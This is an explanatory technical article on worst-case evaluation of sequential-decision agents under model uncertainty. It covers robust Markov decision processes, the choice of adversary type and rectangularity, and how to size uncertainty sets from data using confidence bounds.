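# How much power to give the adversary when stress-testing AI agents under model uncertainty

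## Background: worst-case evaluation when the environment is only partly known

Worst-case evaluation tests an agent when the evaluator knows only roughly how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. An agent here is any system that acts step by step and collects rewards, such as a warehouse robot or a language model that runs commands on a computer. The evaluator considers every environment consistent with the evidence and reports the agent's lowest score among them, rather than its score in one simulated environment. The calculation is usually described as an imagined opponent, the adversary, choosing the environment that hurts the agent most. The evaluator must decide what the adversary may do, for instance whether it must settle on one environment before the run or may switch halfway through. That decision can change the reported score a great deal, and making it well requires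 knowledge of how the real environment behaves.

Worst-case evaluation is meant to protect against errors in the estimated model of an environment. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) start from the observation that estimates of transition probabilities are far from accurate in many practical problems, and that a policy that is optimal for one set of probabilities may not be optimal if they change.

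### One model of the environment

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, which dates from the late 1940s and 1950s, when operations researchers used it for problems such as managing inventories. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a starting state or a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that the process moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action.

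*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses a three-state example that can be recast as a small agent task by naming the states. A coding agent has to fetch one software package after another. Each package is on exactly one of two mirrors, A with probability p or B with probability 1 − p. In the state "ready", the agent tries one mirror. If the package is there, the process moves to "delivered", and if not, to "missing". From either state it returns to "ready" for the next package. Leaving "delivered" earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0.

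A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may use the whole history of the run, but a memoryless policy uses only the current state. In this task, a memoryless policy has a single parameter x, the probability of trying mirror A.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. What the evaluator wants is its expected value when policy π meets transition probabilities P:

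R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

1 − γ can be read as the probability that the run breaks off at each step, so distant rewards count for less because the agent may never reach them. In the package task, each request succeeds with probability xp + (1 − x)(1 − p), and rewards can arrive at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. The discounts on those steps add up to γ/(1 − γ²), which is about 4.74 for γ = 0.9. An agent that always tries mirror A (x = 1) therefore has an expected return of 4.74 × p. With a single trusted model in which p is 0.7, the evaluation is complete once this return is calculated as 3.32.

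### A set of models and its worst case

Suppose now that nobody knows p. The evaluator's best single estimate, the nominal model, has p = 0.7, but the download logs are short and any value from 0.4 to 0.9 is compatible with them. The uncertainty set 𝒫 is the collection of all the models that the evaluator holds possible, here one for each p in that range. The worst-case value of a policy is its expected return under the least favourable of them:

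worst-case value of π = min R(π, P) over all P in 𝒫

The agent that always tries mirror A does worst at p = 0.4, where it gets 1.89. An agent that chooses a mirror by coin toss gets 2.37 whatever p is, because a package missing from one mirror is always on the other.

In this task, the return is a linear function of p, so its minimum is at an end of the range. This need not hold in other tasks. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the worst model lies in the interior of the set, so an evaluator who tries only the extreme cases can miss it.

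The worst-case value is the lowest expected return across the set of models, so it still averages over luck. Even at p = 0.4, an unlucky agent can miss ten packages in a row and finish well below 1.89. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) follows a convention from decision analysis that calls chance events with known probabilities "uncertainty" and unknown probabilities "ambiguity". The minimum is taken only over the ambiguity, though most later writers still call the set of models an "uncertainty set". Iyengar also defines an optimistic value, the maximum over the same set, and the expected return under any model in the set lies between the two. The range is 1.89 to 4.26 for the agent that always tries A, while the two values are equal for the coin-tosser. Reporting both values shows how much the evaluator's ignorance of p matters for a particular agent.

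Most of the literature is about finding the best robust policy. Grand-Clément calls the minimum above the policy evaluation problem and distinguishes it from the robust problem proper, which maximises that minimum over all policies. In the package task, a search among memoryless policies would pick the coin toss, because no other x guarantees as much as 2.37, even though its return at the nominal model is lower (2.37 against 3.32). An evaluator instead has a finished agent, which always tries mirror A, and needs to know how much it can be relied on to earn. A low worst-case value does not change that agent's behaviour, though it may well affect whether anyone deploys it, so the familiar complaint that robust policies are too cautious does not carry over directly. Evaluation can still be difficult with the policy fixed, since Grand-Clément shows that for general uncertainty sets, computing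 the minimum can be NP-hard (no known method solves all such problems in reasonable time) even when the agent has only one action available.

Iyengar describes the minimum as a game in which the decision maker chooses a policy, and an adversary sees it and picks the probabilities that make the reward smallest. Many authors call this player "nature", and *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, says that nature "simulates the worst-case transition function" that the agent should withstand. "The adversary chooses p = 0.4" means the same as "the minimum over the set falls at p = 0.4", so the game doesn't assume that anyone is actually moving packages between mirrors to harm the agent. If the true model belongs to 𝒫, the agent's expected return under it cannot be lower than the minimum over 𝒫. This guarantee holds with or without a real attacker, provided that 𝒫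 includes everything any such attacker can do.

Describing worst-case evaluation as a game is more useful when the agent acts over several steps. The adversary may have to fix one model for the whole run, choose one separately for each state, or choose again at every step, and each of these rules can give a different minimum.

### Sound and conservative figures

Let v* be the lowest expected return that any environment considered possible can produce, and let v be the value the evaluator reports. The reported value is sound if v ≤ v*, meaning that the agent's expected return is at least v in every environment considered possible. It is conservative if v < v*, in which case the expected return is always strictly higher than v.

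Both failures are easy to produce with the two mirrors. An evaluator might simulate only p = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and report the lowest result for the agent that always tries A, which is 3.32. That figure is unsound because p = 0.4 is also possible and gives 1.89. An evaluator who assumes the worst case for each mirror separately, with A holding 40% of the packages and B only 10%, reports 1.18 for the coin-tossing agent, although that agent gets 2.37 in every possible environment.

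The second mistake leaves half of the packages on neither mirror, which contradicts the task description. It comes from minimising over a larger set than the one the evaluator believes in. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) explicitly distinguishes the set of probability laws a person considers possible from the set used in the person's calculation, which may be different. Enlarging the set used in the calculation can't raise the minimum. If that set includes every law considered possible, the figure is sound, though any extra laws may make it conservative. If it omits a possible law, the figure may not be sound.

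It is easy to find a sound figure that isn't useful. No agent in the package task can earn less than 0, so 0 is a sound figure for all of them, but it doesn't help tell them apart. The evaluator therefore wants a sound figure as close to v* as possible.

Soundness also depends on which environments the evaluator considers possible. If mirror A actually holds only 20% of the packages, the agent that always tries it will earn 0.95, so the figure of 1.89 was wrong about the world even though it was sound. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) quantify this risk by building the set of possible parameters from an observed history, so that it contains the true parameters with a probability fixed in advance, 1 − β. The policy they compute then does at least as well as its worst case over that set, with at least that confidence.

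Much of the literature uses "conservative" more loosely. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024), for example, applies it to policies that are overcautious because the uncertainty set represents the statistical evidence badly. Under the strict definition, being low does not by itself make a figure conservative. The drop from 3.32 to 1.89 comes from not knowing p, and only better data on the mirrors can reduce it.

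### Where the theory comes from

Edward Silver wrote an MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, in 1963, but most accounts begin with Satia and Lave's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973). Satia and Lave gave algorithms for two versions of the problem, one a game against the worst case and the other Bayesian. Iyengar later pointed out that they did not say how to construct the set of possible transition matrices, or show that their procedure for finding a fixed policy's worst-case value converges. White and Eldeib, in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994), described the set by linear inequalities, which they thought well suited to statistical confidence limits and verbal statements of likelihood.

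A key idea then came from economics. Epstein and Schneider (2003) studied a person who judges every plan by its worst case over a set of probability laws and judges again as information arrives. Given their other axioms, the later judgements agree with the earlier ones only if the set is "rectangular", a term from earlier work by Chen and Epstein. In a rectangular set, any belief about the next step can be combined with any belief about what comes after. The corresponding property in a Markov decision process is that the choice of transitions out of one state does not restrict the choice for any other state. Any set can be enlarged until it is rectangular, but Epstein and Schneider use an urn example to show that doing so can have drawbacks.

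An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, with between 15 and 45 of them blue. Someone draws a ball, announces first whether it is green, and reveals its colour later. A bet on "blue or green" wins with probability 2/3, whatever the mix. The rectangular set, however, allows the first announcement to follow an urn with 15 green balls and the second to follow an urn with 15 blue ones. No single urn can satisfy both conditions, but under this combination the bet wins with probability only 4/9. A bet on "red or green" has a worst-case winning probability of 1/2 under either set. Using the larger, rectangular set therefore reverses the worst-case ranking of the two bets, and it could do the same to two agents that an evaluator is comparing.

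In 2005, Iyengar introduced rectangularity to Markov decision processes and repeated the urn example to warn that the assumption does not always fit. Nilim and El Ghaoui independently arrived at a similar formulation the same year. With rectangular sets, the step-by-step methods for ordinary Markov decision processes also work for the worst case, and for suitable sets they need only modestly more computation. Wiesemann and colleagues later dropped the assumption and, as Ou and Bi recount, proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which Bagnell, Ng and Schneider had proved in a different way in 2001. They also proved that the best robust policy may need to depend on the past, which is never necessary when the evaluator knows the model.

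## Deciding when the environment commits and what it can see

Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a weak adversary misses changes the agent may meet in deployment, while an overly strong one makes the agent prepare for situations that will never arise. They also criticize many papers for adopting one kind of adversary without discussing what that choice implies about the application. For an evaluator, the choice depends on whether the unknown part of the environment changes during a run, whether several states depend on it, and whether it responds to the agent's action.

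Adversaries fall into three types, depending on when they commit and what they can see. A per-trajectory adversary fixes a single model before the run and keeps it throughout. A per-state adversary also chooses before the run, but it picks the transitions out of each state separately, and they don't have to be consistent with one another. A per-step adversary chooses anew at every step, knowing the run so far, and in some versions it also sees the action the agent has just taken.

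### Does the unknown change during the run?

Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, use a delivery drone to show how an unknown probability can stay fixed or change over time. A dented blade makes the drone drift with some unknown probability that stays the same throughout the flight. Wind also pushes the drone off course, but wind changes, so the probability may differ each time the drone passes the same spot. A town may also try out several positions for its no-fly-zone monitors before settling on one, in which case the drone's chance of detection varies at first and is constant afterwards.

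Iyengar called the two pure cases static and dynamic uncertainty. In the static case, such as the dented blade, the adversary must use the same transition probabilities every time the agent takes the same action in the same state. In the dynamic case, such as the wind, it may choose different probabilities at each visit.

An environment whose rules never change may still need the dynamic treatment. Suppose mirror A in the package task refuses all requests from a client after the tenth. This rule is constant, but the evaluator's model has only the states "ready", "delivered" and "missing", and in that model the chance of getting from "ready" to "delivered" drops to zero partway through the run. Wang and colleagues point out that if a real system contains variables that the model leaves out, its behaviour will seem to depend on the history. An adversary with one fixed set of probabilities can't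 reproduce this dependence, because using one assumes that the real environment is a Markov decision process with the same states as the model. The evaluator can either add the missing variable (here, the number of requests so far) to the state or let the adversary change its choice during the run.

### Do several states share the unknown?

A small change to the package task shows why sharing matters. Each package is still on exactly one mirror, but the evaluator now knows only that p, the probability that a package is on mirror A, lies between 0.1 and 0.9. In stage one, the agent requests a package from mirror A, which succeeds with probability p. In stage two, it requests another package from mirror B, which succeeds with probability 1 − p. The reward is 1 if both requests succeed and 0 otherwise, with no discounting.

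If p is the same for both requests, the expected return is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 at either end of the range, so a per-trajectory adversary can't push the expected return below 0.09. A low p makes the first request less likely to succeed but the second more likely. A per-state adversary avoids this trade-off by using p = 0.1 in stage one and p = 0.9 in stage two. Each request then succeeds with probability 0.1, so the expected return is 0.01.

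Let x be the success probability of stage one and y that of stage two, so that each model is a point (x, y). The possible models satisfy x + y = 1 and form a line segment from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1). If x and y instead vary independently from 0.1 to 0.9, the points fill a square with that segment as a diagonal. The per-state adversary may choose any point in the square, including the corner (0.1, 0.1), where both mirrors are nearly empty.

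The square is the rectangular extension of the line, meaning the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Grand-Clément defines the extension for any uncertainty set 𝒫. For each state s, collect all the transitions P(s) out of that state that occur in some possible model, and then allow every combination across states:

s-rectangular extension of 𝒫 = the product, over all states s, of the sets { P(s) : P in 𝒫 }

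A set that is already rectangular is its own extension. To test whether a set is rectangular, an evaluator can check whether the transitions out of two states share a parameter, or whether some constraint links the parameters of different states. Another test is to build a third model from two possible ones, using the first model's transitions in some states and the second's in the rest. In a rectangular set, the result is always another possible model. In the two-stage job, combining stage one from p = 0.1 with stage two from p = 0.9 gives two nearly empty mirrors, which is impossible, so the uncertainty is coupled.

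Coupling doesn't always affect the worst case. If the agent requests both packages from mirror A, each stage succeeds with probability p and the expected return is p². The possible models now lie on the other diagonal of the square, from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9), which includes the worst corner. Both adversaries choose p = 0.1, so the expected return is 0.01 in either case. The adversaries differ only when the value of p that hurts the agent at one stage helps it at another.

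Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, express this idea as a "simultaneous solvability property". Finding the worst case over the rectangular extension means solving a separate minimisation in each state. If a single possible model solves all of them at once, the extension and the original set have the same worst case. The evaluator of a memoryless agent can therefore compute the per-state worst case and check whether the transitions the adversary chose fit together in one possible model. If they do, the computed worst case is also exact for the original set.

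A successful check for one agent is little evidence about the next. Grand-Clément and his co-authors consider sets that are closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that any average of two possible models is also possible. They prove that the two worst cases agree for every memoryless agent and every choice of rewards only if such a set is rectangular. So if the evaluator uses the extension of a coupled set of this kind, the figure will be conservative for some agent on some task.

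In a navigation example from 2023 course slides on the website of PRISM, a software tool for checking probabilistic models, a vessel has to reach a goal near some shallows. A move in open water adds a penalty of 1, while the shallows add 40 because a human has to intervene. The water is either still or has a current in one of four directions. If the same current lasts for the whole trip, one route has a penalty of 5 in still water and 14.05 on average in the worst current, while a longer route has a penalty of 11 in still water and at most 13. A rectangular set gives what the slides call "too much power to the environment", because the adversary may choose the most damaging current for every state and action and so can push the vessel towards the shallows from any side.

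A route's worst cost over the five fixed models is a fair measure for a short trip. But the mission in the slides takes place between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., and a vessel that is out for most of the day may well meet more than one current. The worst cost over the fixed models would then be too low.

The two-stage job can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the evaluator reports 0.09, and the operator of the mirrors moves some packages between the two requests. If p is 0.1 at the first request and 0.3 at the second, the job succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, which is below the reported figure. If p rises to 0.9 instead, the probability is 0.01, a ninth of the reported figure. In both cases p stayed within the evaluator's range, but the figure was unsound because the evaluator assumed that p would not change between requests.

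### Does the unknown respond to the agent's action?

The agent's chance of success depends on whether it tries mirror A or mirror B. The question is whether the unknown quantity behind those chances can also depend on that choice.

Suppose an agent handles a single request by tossing a fair coin to pick between two actions. Action 1 succeeds with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p, where p can be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the adversary has to choose p before the agent acts, the chance of success is ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5 for any p. If it chooses after seeing the action, it sets p = 0 against action 1 and p = 1 against action 2, and the agent always fails. The conservative figure of 1.18 for the coin-tossing agent in the original package task came from an adversary that chooses after seeing the action.

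Wang and colleagues give an example from inventory control. A shop's stock tomorrow depends on its stock today, the order it places and customer demand, and the distribution of demand is uncertain. An adversary that can choose separately for each state and action can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one. This wouldn't happen in a real market, because customers don't know how much the shop has just ordered. Wang and colleagues think it natural to let the adversary's choice of demand depend on the current stock but not on the order.

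An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if the adversary chooses independently for each state and action, and s-rectangular if it chooses independently for each state but must respect any links between the actions available there. Every uncertainty set has an sa-rectangular extension, which allows every combination of its transitions across states and actions. In the coin-toss example, this extension includes a model in which both actions always fail.

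Some environments do respond to the action, such as a person who reads the agent's message before deciding how cooperative to be. An sa-rectangular set can also be right when the environment doesn't respond. If different companies run the two mirrors and stock them independently, both may be nearly empty, so a separate unknown for each action describes them accurately.

An adversary gains nothing from seeing an action it can already predict. In an example by Suilen and colleagues, an agent chooses between two actions that each lead to a reward of 50 or 100. The first action leads to 50 with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, where q is between 0.1 and 0.9. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected reward of 75 if the adversary sets q first, but only 55 if the adversary sees the action before setting q. An agent that always takes the first action has an expected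 reward of 55 in both cases, because the adversary knows the agent's policy and can set q = 0.9 from the start. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to decide whether the adversary sees the action when the agent always does the same thing in the same state. The decision can matter a lot for agents that choose at random. Bovy and colleagues construct a small problem in which the best return an agent can guarantee is 150 if the adversary moves first and 30 if it sees the action.

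### From the answers to an adversary

Grand-Clément sorts changing environments by what the adversary has observed when it chooses the transitions for a step. It may have seen the current state and the action, or the state only, or neither. In the last case it picks a complete model from 𝒫 before learning which state the agent has reached, although it knows all the earlier states and actions. An adversary that sees more can do everything that a less informed one can, so its worst-case value is never higher. The per-trajectory adversary is weaker than all of these, since it amounts to a changing adversary that happens to choose the same model every time. This gives the following order:

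worst case after state and action ≤ worst case after state only ≤ worst case before state ≤ worst case with one model throughout

The uncertainty sets have a matching order. The original set lies inside its s-rectangular extension, which lies inside its sa-rectangular extension, so the worst case falls or stays the same as the set grows. Grand-Clément proves that, for memoryless agents, an adversary that chooses at every step after seeing the state achieves the same worst case as one that fixes a single model from the s-rectangular extension before the run. If the adversary also sees the action, the same holds for the sa-rectangular extension.

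When the set is rectangular and the agent is memoryless, the adversary gains nothing from being able to change the transitions during a run. The agent behaves the same way whenever it returns to a state, and with discounting over an unlimited run, the future from that state also looks the same each time. The transitions that did the most damage on the first visit will therefore do the most damage on later visits too. In a run with a fixed number of steps, the future depends on how many steps are left, so Grand-Clément treats the same state at different steps as different states. The argument fails for agents that learn during a run, because they can exploit an environment that stays the same.

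The table applies these results to a memoryless agent and gives the worst case for the two-stage job and for the coin toss between two actions.

| The unknown quantity | Adversary | Minimise over | Two-stage job | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed, and several states share it | Per-trajectory | The original set | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Stays fixed, with a separate value in each state | Per-state | The s-rectangular extension | 0.01 | 0.5 |
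| Changes, but doesn't respond to the current action | Per-step, sees the state | The s-rectangular extension | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Changes and responds to the current action | Per-step, sees the state and action | The sa-rectangular extension | 0.01 | 0 |

To report 0.09 for the two-stage job, an evaluator needs to know both that p stays fixed and that the two stages share it. If each stage had its own p, it wouldn't matter whether the values changed. Sharing p wouldn't limit the adversary if p could change to any value in its range between requests, because the agent is in only one stage at a time and the adversary could choose the worst p for that stage.

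Evaluators often make this decision unknowingly when they choose how to write down their uncertainty. Someone who runs an agent in a list of simulators and reports the lowest average score is using a per-trajectory adversary, since each run stays in one simulator. Suilen and colleagues describe the formal version of such a list, the multi-environment Markov decision process, and note that it is generally not rectangular. Someone who writes down an interval for each transition probability has an interval Markov decision process, which is always sa-rectangular. The same evidence about p could go into either format, but a list of values gives 0.09 for the two-stage job, provided the list includes an end of the range, while a separate interval for each stage gives 0.01.

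### An adversary that gains by changing

Grand-Clément has an example with only two states and one action in which the whole difference comes from the environment's freedom to change. The states can represent two servers, 0 and 1, that handle an agent's requests. A request earns 1 if it goes to the same server as the previous request, where the agent's files are already loaded, and 0 otherwise. The agent begins on server 0. A router sends each request to server 0 with probability x and to server 1 with probability 1 − x, regardless of where the agent is, and x can be anything from 0 to 1. Both states share x, so the uncertainty is coupled.

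Suppose first that x is fixed, and let the discount factor be 0.9. The first request earns x on average. Before every later request, the agent is on server 0 with probability x and on server 1 with probability 1 − x, so it stays where it is with probability x² + (1 − x)². The discounts on these later requests add up to 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, and the expected return is

x + 9(x² + (1 − x)²) = 18x² − 17x + 9

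At x = 1 the agent never leaves server 0 and earns 10, the highest return possible. At x = 0 it moves to server 1 once and stays there, for a return of 9. The return is lowest, about 4.99, at x = 17/36 (about 0.47). An evaluator who tried only the two extreme routers would report a minimum of 9, which is too high even if x never changes.

If x can change, the router can alternate between the servers, starting with server 1, so that every request reaches the wrong server and the return is 0. Routers commonly alternate like this to share out work. A per-state adversary also reduces the return to 0 by setting x = 0 on server 0 and x = 1 on server 1.

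The changing adversary doesn't need to see the current state here, because it knows where the agent started and each of its choices determines the next server. Now suppose a coin toss decides the starting server and the adversary must choose before learning the result. The agent has an even chance of earning 1 on the first request. After that, the adversary knows where the agent is and can deny it any further reward, so the worst case is 0.5. With this random start, the worst case is still 0 if the adversary sees the current server, and 5 if it must keep a single x.

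Because 4.99 and 0 are so far apart, the evaluator should find out how the router works before reporting either figure. If the router's configuration shows that x is constant, 4.99 is sound. If it is unclear whether x is constant, evidence about its range can still narrow the gap. For example, if logs show that x stays between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst fixed router still has x = 0.47, so the per-trajectory figure stays at 4.99. But the worst a changing router can now do is let the agent stay on its server with probability 0.4 at each request, which raises the per-step figure from 0 to 4.

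## Sizing the uncertainty set from data

The harm a changing router can do depends on the range of x, and an evaluator usually has to estimate such a range from a limited log. Suppose the log in the package task from the first section lists 20 packages, 14 of them on mirror A. The natural estimate is p = 0.7, but 14 out of 20 could easily come from p = 0.6 or p = 0.8. The evaluator needs a rule for deciding which values of p to keep, and some assurance that the true value is among them.

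### What coverage guarantees

A confidence region is a set computed from data by a rule that captures the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of error the evaluator accepts, often 0.05. For a single unknown probability, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple region containing every value within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the frequency seen in n independent observations. With δ = 0.05 and 20 packages, the margin is 0.30, so the region for p runs from 0.40 to 1, and the agent that always tries mirror A has a worst-case value of 1.88. If 70% of the packages are still on A with more observations, the worst-case value rises to 2.86 after 200 and 3.17 after 2,000, close to the nominal model's 3.32.

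If the set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case return over the set is a lower bound on the agent's true expected return with at least that probability. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, prove this for sets of any shape, rectangular or not. The argument doesn't depend on the agent, so the same set works for any number of agents, including those the evaluator picks after looking at the log.

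This guarantee holds whenever the set contains the true model, but it can also hold when the set misses it. Suppose the set runs from 0.4 to 0.9 and the true p is 0.95. The agent that always tries A still earns 4.50, far more than the reported 1.89. Only a miss on the low side can hurt this agent, so the evaluator can allocate all of δ to that side. With the log of 20 packages, the margin shrinks to √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) = 0.27 and the worst case rises from 1.88 to 2.02. However, the new figure gives no guarantee for an agent that always tries mirror B, which is harmed by high values of p.

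### The usual radius

When an action can lead to more than two states, as in most tasks, the usual set contains every next-state distribution within some L1 distance of the observed frequencies. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each state, and it is never more than 2. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018), in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, say these sets are common because they are easy to build from samples and because linear programming can find the worst distribution in them.

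A radius of r lets the adversary move a total probability of up to r/2 from good next states to the worst one. In an example by Ho and his co-authors, four next states are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 and have estimated probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, for an average of 2.6. With a radius of 0.65, the adversary can move all 0.2 from the best state and 0.125 from the second-best to the worst, lowering the average to 1.75.

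The radius comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality many times. The L1 distance between the observed and true distributions is twice the largest gap between them over all groups of next states, where the gap is the observed probability of the group minus its true probability. With S possible next states there are 2^S groups, but the empty group and the complete one never show a gap. For any other group, the chance of a gap of ε/2 or more is at most exp(−nε²/2). Adding up these chances gives an inequality published by Weissman and colleagues in 2003, which Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, restate and tighten for distributions with many outcomes:

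P(L1 distance ≥ ε) ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−nε²/2)

With A actions there are SA state-action pairs, and the evaluator wants all their regions to be right at once. Allowing each pair a failure probability of δ/(SA) keeps the total below δ. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ/(SA) and solving for ε gives

radius = √( (2/n) · ln( SA(2^S − 2)/δ ) )

where n is the number of observed transitions from that pair. For 20 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 21.24. The radius is 0.65 at n = 100 and 0.21 at n = 1,000. For ten visits or fewer it exceeds 2, so the data rule out nothing and the adversary may send the agent wherever it likes. A single step that the log barely covers can therefore dominate the worst case.

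The table shows how the radius responds to a change in one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 possible next states, δ = 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| δ = 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Only 4 possible next states | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Number of visits depends on earlier results (at most 1,000) | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The radius grows slowly as the required confidence rises, since δ appears only inside the logarithm. It grows faster with the number of next states, S, because the logarithm also contains 2^S, which makes the squared radius grow roughly in proportion to S. An evaluator who knows which transitions are possible should therefore use that knowledge. *What Are the Odds?* (2024), a paper on estimating probabilities from simulated runs, replaces S in the exponent with the number of states the action can reach. With two such states, the L1 region is the same as Hoeffding's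 interval.

The last row is for logs in which an agent chose where to go next based on what it had seen. The number of visits to a state is then random, but the inequality above assumes a fixed n. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) handles this by requiring the bound to hold for every possible number of visits at once, which multiplies the quantity inside the logarithm by the largest number of visits allowed.

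A radius of 0.1 for all 80 pairs would take about 4,250 observations of each, or 340,000 in total. Without more data, the evaluator can still shrink the set by accepting less confidence. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) studies this trade-off in a class of problems that includes continuous states, and proves that for any desired accuracy and any confidence below 100%, some sample size and radius achieve both.

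### Separate regions and joint regions

Each state-action pair has its own L1 region, and together these regions form an sa-rectangular set. This structure adds further pessimism because the adversary can move every estimate to the worst edge of its region at the same time, while independent estimation errors are hardly ever all at their worst together.

For a simplified estimate of how much this matters, suppose each of the 80 pairs contributes one estimation error, measured in units of its standard deviation, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The error in the agent's return is the sum of these errors, each weighted by 1/√80, so its standard deviation is 1.

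With separate intervals, each must hold with probability 1 − 0.05/80, so each extends 3.42 standard deviations on either side of its estimate. The adversary sets all 80 errors to −3.42 and lowers the return by 80 × 3.42/√80 = 30.6 units. A joint region limits the sum of the squared errors. With 95% probability that sum is below 101.9, so the region is a ball of radius √101.9 = 10.1, and the adversary can lower the return by at most 10.1 units. It still pushes all 80 estimates in the harmful direction, but by only 1.13 standard deviations each.

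Statistical theory favours the joint region. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) note in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that with enough data, the smallest possible confidence sets are ellipsoids (stretched balls) around the best estimate of the whole model. These sets are not rectangular, which makes the worst case hard to compute. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) show in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the smallest rectangular set around a ball is larger in volume than the ball by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of states. Most of the extra volume is near the corners, where many estimates are extreme together.

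However, the evaluator reports a return, not a volume, and the joint region is not always the better choice. If the return depends equally on only four of the 80 estimates, separate intervals allow a shift of 3.42 × √4 = 6.8 units, while the ball-shaped joint region still allows 10.1 because the adversary can concentrate the whole error on those four. In this calculation, separate intervals allow a smaller shift whenever the return depends equally on eight estimates or fewer.

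A joint region must also be paired with an adversary that keeps one model for the whole run. If the adversary may choose separately for each state and action, it minimises over the sa-rectangular extension of the ball, in which each error can reach 10.1 regardless of the others. The shift is then 90 units, three times as large as with the separate intervals. An evaluator who needs an adversary that chooses separately should build separate regions from the start instead of enlarging a joint one.

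### Using prior knowledge and the agent's own values

For this weighted sum, even 10.1 units is far too much. The sum has a standard deviation of 1, so chance lowers it by no more than 1.64 units with 95% probability. The ball is larger because it protects every possible weighting at once. An evaluator with one agent could in principle require less protection, and Petrik and several co-authors have worked on how to do so.

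Part of their approach is Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over models that expresses their beliefs before seeing the data, and updates it with the log. If all values of p were equally likely beforehand, then after 14 packages out of 20 on mirror A, there is a 95% probability that p is at least 0.51. This raises the worst-case value of the agent that always tries A from 2.02 to 2.43. Most of the improvement comes from avoiding Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose. An exact binomial bound, which needs no prior, already gives 2.33. The coin-tossing agent gets 2.37 in every case, so the choice of statistical method determines which agent has the better guarantee here.

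A 95% frequentist region covers the true model in at least 95% of repeated data sets, whatever that model is, whereas a 95% Bayesian region contains it with 95% probability given the observed data, provided that the prior is reasonable.

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, build a Bayesian region by drawing many models from the updated distribution and choosing the smallest L1 radius around their average that leaves out less than a fraction δ/(SA) of the draws. They then argue that this region is larger than necessary, because it gives a guarantee for every possible value function (a list of the expected return from each state onwards), while a particular agent's worst case involves only one. They show that a set is adequate for a given value function if and only if it contains a distribution whose expected value at the next step is, with probability 1 − δ/(SA), no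 higher than the true expected value, so the set doesn't have to contain the true distribution.

The worst-case value function depends on the uncertainty set, but the set is supposed to fit the value function. The RSVF method therefore alternates between the two. It computes the worst case for the current set and checks whether the set is adequate for the resulting value function. If not, it builds a new set that is adequate for all the value functions found so far.

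Petrik and Russell tested this on a single action leading to one of five states worth 1 to 5, using 200 simulated data sets for each sample size and a target of 95% confidence. A method with no slack should overstate the return in about 5% of cases. RSVF did so in 5%, whereas the Hoeffding and Bayesian regions never did, so their estimates were lower than the target required. On two complete decision problems, RSVF gave the tightest estimates of the three but also never overstated the return, so some slack remained. In the conference version, Russel and Petrik add that the method doesn't give frequentist guarantees, because the worst-case value function, though fixed for a given data set, varies across repeated data sets along with the estimates it is meant to guard against.

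A frequentist can sometimes avoid this. For a run of fixed length, the evaluator can work backwards from the last step, using a fresh part of the log for each step, so that the values of the next states are fixed before the new data are used. Hoeffding's inequality then applies directly to the expected next value. At n = 100, the margin for the 80 pairs at one step is 0.19 times the range of the values, compared with up to 0.33 for the L1 region. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a refinement, the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the observed variance and is tighter when the next states have similar values.

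Behzadian et al. keep full coverage but change the shape of the region. In their example, an action leads to one of three final states with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the average model gives an expected reward of 0.19. Errors that confuse the two good states are harmless, so the region can be long in that direction if it is narrow towards the bad state. At 80% confidence, an ordinary L1 region guarantees only −0.06, while a reshaped region of about the same volume guarantees 0.16. The guarantee depends on the region's span, which is how far the expected next value can vary within it.

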